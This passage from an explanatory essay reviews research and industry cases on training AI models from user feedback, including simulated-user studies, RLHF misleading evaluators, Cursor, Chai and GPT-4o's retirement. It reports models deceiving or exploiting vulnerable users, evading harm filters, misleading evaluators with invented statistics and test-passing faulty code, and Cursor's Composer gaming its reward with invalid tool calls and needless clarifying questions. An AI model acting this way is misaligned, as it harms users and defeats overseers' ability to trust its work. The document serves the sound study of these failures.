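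The researchers suggest inspecting conversations that resemble the training data, but outside testers usually cannot do this because only the developer has that data. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal harmful behavior either. When the researchers gave the therapy model a hidden scratchpad for planning its replies, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

### Safety data and filters

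Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by mixing in examples of safe behaviour. They added comparisons from two public safety datasets to every round, and in some runs these made up 75% of the training data. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it lowered the models' scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. A developer who relied on those benchmarks might have believed the remedy had worked.

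The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used a written set of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that added the rejected conversations to the negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The filter had access to the error message, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But an evasion such as a question about the weather in New York looks harmless on its own. The filter removed the lies from the top-rated conversations, so the evasions were the best-rated answers left for training.

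The filters failed differently in therapy talk and political questions. They detected most of the harmful conversations and removed many of them. Those that remained were much milder, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. A developer can therefore check every training example and find no problem, yet still train a harmful model.

### Later tests on other models

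Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rebuilt three of the four settings, leaving out booking, and trained 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable, and they measured how much more harmful each model became towards those users than towards the others.

Larger models exploited users less in therapy talk but more in the other two settings. The rank correlation between size and exploitation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.84 for therapy talk, 0.81 for action advice and 0.72 for political questions. To find out why, the researchers gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after they also told the model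 about users' vulnerabilities and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

The experiment also qualifies the 2024 results because some models earned high ratings without causing harm. Asking the user a question, for instance, raised the rating in both advice settings. Safety training also mattered. In therapy talk, 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation, but two models of that size without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models.

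The training method may explain part of the difference from 2024. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five answers to the same message and reinforced the better ones, so it learned mostly from answers it already tended to give. Williams and colleagues selected the top ten of 160 conversations, which is more likely to pick up a rare harmful answer. A model's initial behaviour was a poor predictor of its behaviour after training. Three of the Qwen models began with no measurable exploitation, yet the smallest of the three finished with more exploitation than two even smaller models did.

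Existing benchmarks did not reliably predict which models would exploit users. Models that scored as less sycophantic before training tended to exploit users less in action advice (correlation −0.87), but the score did not significantly predict exploitation in therapy talk. A sycophancy test therefore seems most useful when the harmful behaviour resembles what it measures.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also used KTO on conversations with simulated users, some of whom gave biased feedback. When nearly 40% of them were biased, Qwen2.5-7B became substantially less honest. This threshold is much higher than 2%, but it is based on a general honesty score, whereas Williams and colleagues looked for harm to the exploitable users themselves. A model that targets a small group of users could still score well on general honesty.

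All 11 models in the 2026 experiment date from before 2025. It is not known whether the findings hold for the far larger assistants now in use.

### How realistic is simulated feedback?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built in many of the weaknesses the models learned to exploit. They instructed the simulated users to like harmful answers and described users as gullible in the notes. In the action-advice setting, users who tried something harmful then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

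Williams and colleagues concede that some of this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because the feedback only has to be plausible for a small minority of users. Some people do want validation, give a rating before they know the consequences, or cannot see what the assistant did. Claude users' higher approval of risky conversations gives this some support.

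The reply is evidence against the claim that such training is safe, but it does not show that a given product will exploit its users. That would require real exploitable users to reward harmful answers consistently and share some feature that a model could detect, and a developer to give their ratings enough weight. Eshuijs and colleagues found that two language models often disagreed about how satisfied a simulated user would be, which is a reason to be cautious about any precise rate from such simulations.

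The researchers also expect users' ratings to be easier to game than those of paid annotators. A chatbot may have access to a user's history and adapt to it, but it usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Real evaluators working against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such tricks work on real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write computer programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. A program earned a reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem,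 a rule that imitated how the evaluators checked code.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers or writers, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers compared their judgments on 250 questions per task with the known answers.

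| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

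With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see.

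Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiment). They found that the code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to about 480. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they couldn't recognise a right answer. Training could therefore reward little except a convincing argument.

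Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. They switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, supplied the full passages and had the model reason before answering. In this new setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little. Contrary to the critics' claim, it does not by itself explain the original decline in accuracy, because changing the model and the prompt was enough to stop it.

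*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that truncation is common among developers with less computing power than the leading companies, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check long documents. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the original paper did not mention either limitation. The human evaluators did have the passage, so they had information that was missing from the reward model meant to stand in for them.

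The critics did not repeat the human part of the study. The evaluators' errors are still good evidence that training can produce outputs that mislead careful people, but weaker evidence that ordinary training does so. The criticism weakens the programming result less. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) still cites both 2024 studies as evidence that training on feedback can lead to manipulation or dishonesty.

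### Ratings given after the consequences

The evaluators in Wen's study might have done better with more time, but a customer who asks a shopping assistant for advice cannot know how good the advice was until she has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people should rate an answer only after seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the method uses a language model to simulate what the customer does and what happens next.

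Let *U(s)* be the customer's benefit if the true state of the world is *s*, such as whether a television has the screen she needs. After the conversation, she holds beliefs *b* about that state. The simulator has its own prediction *P*, made without reading the assistant's claims. In simplified form, the two ratings are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

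Suppose the customer needs an 8K screen, and buying a television is worth 1 to her if it has one and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely tells her that it does, and she becomes 90% confident. The lie's foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is higher than the value of 0 for an honest answer that leads her to buy nothing. If the simulator gives the television only a 5% chance of having an 8K screen, the lie's hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, which is lower than the honest answer's 0. The simulator can be somewhat wrong without rewarding the lie, because nothing the assistant tells the customer changes *P*.

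Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace where the assistant could see the products' features and the customer could not. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and predicted the outcomes. A purchase that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest cost $800 scored 0.8.

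When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average benefit fell below zero, meaning that they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, which were given after the simulated outcome, both measures rose. In one example, no television on offer had an 8K screen. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly stated that none did. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results, and in a study with real participants, hindsight training improved their outcomes and satisfaction.

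The training also affected behaviour outside the shop. On public tests that included truthfulness and sycophancy, the model trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original, and the hindsight model did better. Williams and colleagues had often found no change on such tests. The results may differ because the shopping assistant learned to make false factual claims to customers in general, which a truthfulness test is well suited to detect.

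People can easily check whether a television has an 8K screen, but the results of advice about a marriage or a career may take years to appear and have many other causes. Hindsight also depends on the person recognising the harm, and Claude users who had adopted a false belief mostly did not. In the *Hamilton* example, a user who was told that the booking had succeeded would learn the truth at the theatre and could rate the assistant accordingly. But a user whom the assistant had talked out of going would have no missing tickets to discover and might still think the advice was good.

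## Accepted code and return visits as reward

Some AI developers train models on implicit feedback, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. She accepts the suggestion to get on with her work, not to rate it. Her later behaviour can correct a hasty first reaction, since she may delete bad code an hour after accepting it. That correction reaches the model only if the AI developer counts deletions and waits long enough to see them.

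### Accepted and rejected suggestions at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on the suggestions people accept and reject. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

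The post illustrates this with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is 0.15 for showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A developer who wanted a different threshold *t* could set the reward to 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

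Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. Let *s* be the state of the programmer's code, *a* the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), *R* the reward and π the probability that the model with weights θ takes that action. The direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

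Each update makes the model more likely to repeat accepted suggestions in similar situations and less likely to repeat rejected ones. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is updating. Because every update changes the model, the company releases the new version to users and collects their reactions before the next step. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a new model every few months.

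The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jain does not give the rates themselves, but suppose programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model. For the same amount of work, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which programmers would accept about 303 and reject 487 instead of 700. The improvement would then consist almost entirely of fewer interruptions. That is useful, but a reader who saw only the 28% figure might think the model had become more helpful in other ways.

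Exposure bias remains, because users can't accept a suggestion that the model withholds. Policy gradient methods let the model act somewhat randomly, so it occasionally shows a suggestion it would normally withhold. The less often it does this, the less Cursor learns about whether withholding suggestions was a mistake.

A rejection is also harder to identify than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reproduction of the method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A long suggestion that a programmer checks for 12 seconds and then accepts would therefore count as rejected.

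### How Cursor's coding agent exploited its reward

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs tests to check that the new version is no worse.

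In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer fails a task 80% of the time. Attempting the task gives an average reward of −0.6, while an invalid call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

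Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. A neutral reward for doing nothing teaches the Tab model to stay silent at the right moments, but it can also let an agent that has accepted a task avoid the work. Some questions are useful, so Cursor could not penalise them all. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

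Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits like these are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed when Composer exploited the reward. They also credit monitoring, not users' complaints, with exposing the unnecessary questions.

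### Longer conversations at Chai

Companion chatbots have no task that a user can check, so their developers need other signs of success. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find them at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers wanted to make the chatbots more engaging and better at retaining users.

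The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained a reward model on users' behaviour in 50 million partial conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting after a reply, and another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of asking for another. For each response, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Users' behaviour trained the reward model but did not change the chatbot's own weights. The researchers planned to retrain both models on new conversations later.

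Three reward models were tested for 30 days on separate groups of new users, and each was compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

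The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of roughly 4.5 points, so the test doesn't clearly separate the bottom two rows. But the reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least, so the increases of up to 70% in conversation length that Chai achieved in other tests are weak evidence of better retention.

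Explicit ratings were a less useful training signal for Chai. About 84% of them were four stars out of four, and reward models trained to predict ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

Conversation length and retention don't measure whether the conversations helped users. If a user feels better after a chat and goes to bed, the last reply counts as a failure because she stopped talking. A lonely user who talks for hours and returns every day produces almost only positive examples. OpenAI used daily return to choose between finished versions of GPT-4o, whereas Chai used predicted engagement in choosing every reply.

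The closest later evidence comes from a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a message would receive a "Love" reaction. In a live A/B test, a version of the assistant trained with a moderate weight on this prediction received 9.7% more "Love" reactions than the original, and a version trained with a heavy weight received 28% more. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

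The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often react warmly to goodbyes, which would have trained the model to say them more. Chai's reward had the opposite bias, since it penalised whatever came last. Both biases result from when in a conversation people give the signal, and can arise even if users do not prefer the resulting behaviour. The experiment does not show what companion apps now train on or how their users fare.

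### Complaints found in conversations

Many people who never press a rating button still tell an assistant that it has misunderstood them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit ratings. It uses a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had looked for signs of how users felt, following criteria derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%.

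DRIFT turns each complaint into a preference comparison, with the answer that annoyed the user as the rejected one. The model in training writes the preferred answer after reading the conversation, including the complaint. Training uses direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model. For each new round, the updated model writes new preferred answers, while the rejected answers stay the same. Before the first round, the researchers also trained the model on 491 cases in which ChatGPT had satisfied the user after a complaint.

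Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Its length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers may account for much of the gain.

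The complaints themselves may also have contributed little. When the researchers hid them from the model while it wrote its new answers, the results were only slightly worse. They also tried the method on a dataset with no real users, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and WildBench scores rose by a similar amount (2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger). Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from pairing old bad answers with new ones. If so, DRIFT shows that complaints are an easy way to find bad answers, but not that the model learned what people were complaining about.

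DRIFT is also not a full feedback loop, because the user complaints it used were about ChatGPT's answers and nobody in the experiment reacted to the newly trained models. Its approach depends on the assumption that another model's mistakes are worth avoiding too, whereas Cursor works hard to learn from reactions to its current model.

Researchers disagree about whether the content of complaints helps in training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained on answers that a stronger model had rewritten in response to users' complaints. This helped on short questions but not on WildBench. They also found that praise can be a poor training signal, because some users had praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

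Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies partly with the language models that researchers use as judges. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

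A language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers had planted the errors, because the model agreed well with people on those and complaints still helped.

*DRIFT* reduces a complaint to a verdict on the whole answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to find the part that caused it. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives a full sentence, and objects. For each token in the answer, let *p* be its probability when the model cannot see the objection and *q* its probability when it can, with the rest of the conversation unchanged. The training signal for that token is

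$$\log\frac{q}{p}$$

Tokens that the objection makes less likely get a negative signal, so training discourages them. In this case, they should be the superfluous words after "yes".

Some complaints should not change the model for everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the recipe may still suit the next person. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a model classified only 48% of complaints as applying to all users with the same request. Users can also be dissatisfied without complaining, so their silence can't be taken as approval. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collected users' thoughts as well as their messages, found more dissatisfaction in the thoughts than in the messages.

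### Accepted, kept and correct

Programmers can run code and often return to edit it, which provides two checks that companion chats lack. A programmer who later deletes code has had time to see what it does, so the deletion resembles the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment. These checks make training on behaviour safer for code than for companion chats, though neither check is complete.

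GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but its article *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model offers 100 suggestions of 10 characters, and programmers accept 40 and keep them all. Another offers 100 suggestions of 60 characters, and programmers accept 30 but later delete half of that text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 40% against 30%, although programmers keep 900 characters from the second and only 400 from the first.

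GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. A newer model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of that model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong suggestions full of comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments.

Programmers who use coding agents discard much of the agents' code before they commit a change, which means saving it to the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. A reward based only on the agent's first draft would not account for the code that programmers later discarded.

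Yet programmers keep more of an agent's code when they write less themselves. In vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when programmers and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues caution that the difference could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in collaborative ones and 0.12 in human-only ones. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the scanner can make mistakes, but the figures don't support the idea that programmers kept more code because it was safer.

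How long accepted code lasts is not a reliable measure of its quality either. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked agent-written code accepted into 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify it sooner than human-written code. But a file's size and recent history predicted later changes better than the code itself did. Whatever its quality, code can last for years because nobody opens the file, or disappear because the project drops a feature.

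Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method of counting. Code from assistants that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly all the methods they tried. In 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, people appeared to modify code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code. When the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only three comparisons still showed this difference, no more than random labels would produce. A company that used long-term survival as a reward would have to make the same choices about how to count.

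Tests avoid the problem of human inattention, and developers can use them without any users. In one kind of training task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program, asks its Composer 2.5 model to rebuild the feature, and uses the program's tests as the reward. Cursor reports that training on such artificial tasks at large scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Tests also cover only what their writers thought to check, which is how faulty programs got past the evaluators in Wen's experiment.

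Later edits also take time to arrive, but Cursor's method needs feedback on the current model. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a bug that surfaced three weeks later would come from a model about 100 versions old. Cursor could still use the bug to evaluate its models, but it would come too late for the update that rewarded the code.

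Code acceptance is therefore a safer reward mainly when mistakes break the program or quickly annoy its author. Security flaws often do neither. The vibe-coded commits introduced about one vulnerability per 2,100 lines, and a program may run well despite such a flaw. Unless a test or a reviewer finds it in time, the programmer keeps the line and the model is rewarded for it.

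## Customers who protest, leave or choose another model

Customers can react to a whole product as well as to a single output, such as a few lines of suggested code. They can complain or go elsewhere, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman named voice and exit in 1970. Developers can learn from a complaint what a customer wants and weigh it against other evidence. Customers who leave usually don't explain why, and later training and testing no longer include their ratings.

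### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users told OpenAI that it was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

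Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He added that the company would watch how many people used the model in deciding when to retire it.

User feedback had helped create the model that the protesters wanted back. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, cites people involved in GPT-4o's training. They said that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' choices. People inside OpenAI also credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

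### Growth targets and personality settings

After users got GPT-4o back, ChatGPT could still switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in late September 2025. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations where they wanted it most.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers could soon choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI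 later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI's 5% growth target concerned far more people than the protest did. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, one-fiftieth of the target. The share may have been higher in October, but keeping these users happy could hardly have produced the growth OpenAI wanted. If the company made later models warmer to reach its target, it did so mainly for people who had never joined the protest.

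Offering settings is an easier way to satisfy a minority than changing the default for everyone. OpenAI could also use the settings to identify some of the users who want warmth and track their ratings separately, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

### Why OpenAI retired the model

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for ChatGPT. They wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI now considered the replacement ready because it had improved the personality of newer models and most use had moved to GPT-5.2.

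The announcement did not cite harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Altman had said publicly in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI also faced lawsuits over suicides and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users, and a California judge consolidated 13 of them shortly before the company withdrew the model.

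The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If 5% of daily users had access, the 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Some of the other 98% may also have preferred it, but not enough to open the menu every time. This is another case of exposure bias, because OpenAI made the model hard to reach before counting its users.

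The number of people the figure represents is also unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while To Vima gives a possible total in the hundreds of thousands. Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of daily users, which fits the larger estimate better.

### From customer reactions to training data

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but did not explain how. It may have trained the models on ratings from people who preferred GPT-4o. Or employees may have read the complaints and then written new instructions for the model, or paid raters to reward a warmer tone.

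| Customer reaction | Reported effect | Did it become training signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs of answers | Trained updates to GPT-4o | Yes, according to people involved |
| Protests in August 2025 | GPT-4o's return, changes to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Not disclosed |
| Share of users still choosing GPT-4o | Helped OpenAI justify retirement | No evidence |
| Petitions against retirement in 2026 | None known | No evidence |

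The protest therefore most clearly influenced the selection route, where OpenAI decided which models to keep, but even there its effect was temporary. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models the feedback had shaped, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after removing GPT-4o.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who were building their own versions of the model with OpenAI's API, the service that gives software developers access to its models, and using the original GPT-4o to train them. But on 17 February OpenAI also removed from the API the version that was updated along with ChatGPT. The latest fixed version still available there dates from November 2024, before the 2025 updates that made the model more flattering.

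### How far the protesters spoke for other users

Most of what is known about the protest comes from posts by a small number of people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts, or almost ten posts each. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement.

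Both studies found reasons beyond a liking for flattery. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person called its sudden loss a "huge blow" to a creative business. Lai also found that the loss of choice was central to the protest. Paying customers objected that OpenAI had decided for them which model to use.

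Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. About 40% of those with interpretable text gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two categories.

Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. The sample almost guarantees a low figure, because people who had moved to Claude or Gemini without regret had little reason to keep posting #keep4o, and those who liked GPT-5 had none. The figure is therefore weak evidence that users preferred protesting to leaving. The posts are good evidence of why some people wanted GPT-4o, but very weak evidence of how many did.

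A small group can still alert a developer to a serious loss that doesn't show up in an A/B test's averages. OpenAI could reasonably treat the August protest as evidence that some customers needed more notice, without treating it as a vote on which model was better.

The same argument applies to people whom GPT-4o harmed, who are less likely to organise. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These percentages do not show that the chatbot caused the problems. But they are close to the 0.1% of users who still used GPT-4o, so a company that listens to protests from that group has no good reason to ignore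 a similar number of users who have not protested.

Attachment also makes a protest harder to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, strong loyalty may be partly a product of the training. Months with GPT-4o may also have shifted the protesters' standards, so that answers they would once have found friendly seemed cold. Neither study measured those standards before people used the model, so the posts could be explained equally well by a taste for warmth that users already had.

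### Political identity and the choice of a model

The protesters stayed and told OpenAI what they wanted, but a developer gets no such warning when customers with particular views gradually choose a competitor. Törnberg and colleagues describe how this could make AI models diverge politically, in a process they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. People with different politics choose different assistants, each developer trains on feedback from its own users, and the resulting political differences between assistants influence which one people choose next.

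A companion experiment gives evidence that party identity affects which AI system people choose. In it, 1,884 people in the United States evaluated answers from four systems, then chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the brand names, while others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

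The difference between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later one, which paid participants for accuracy, so payment did not remove the effect of politics. Participants were also loyal to models they knew, with 71% returning to one they had previously preferred. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of about 65% without brand names and 77% with them, so a familiar name may add to this loyalty but does not explain most of it.

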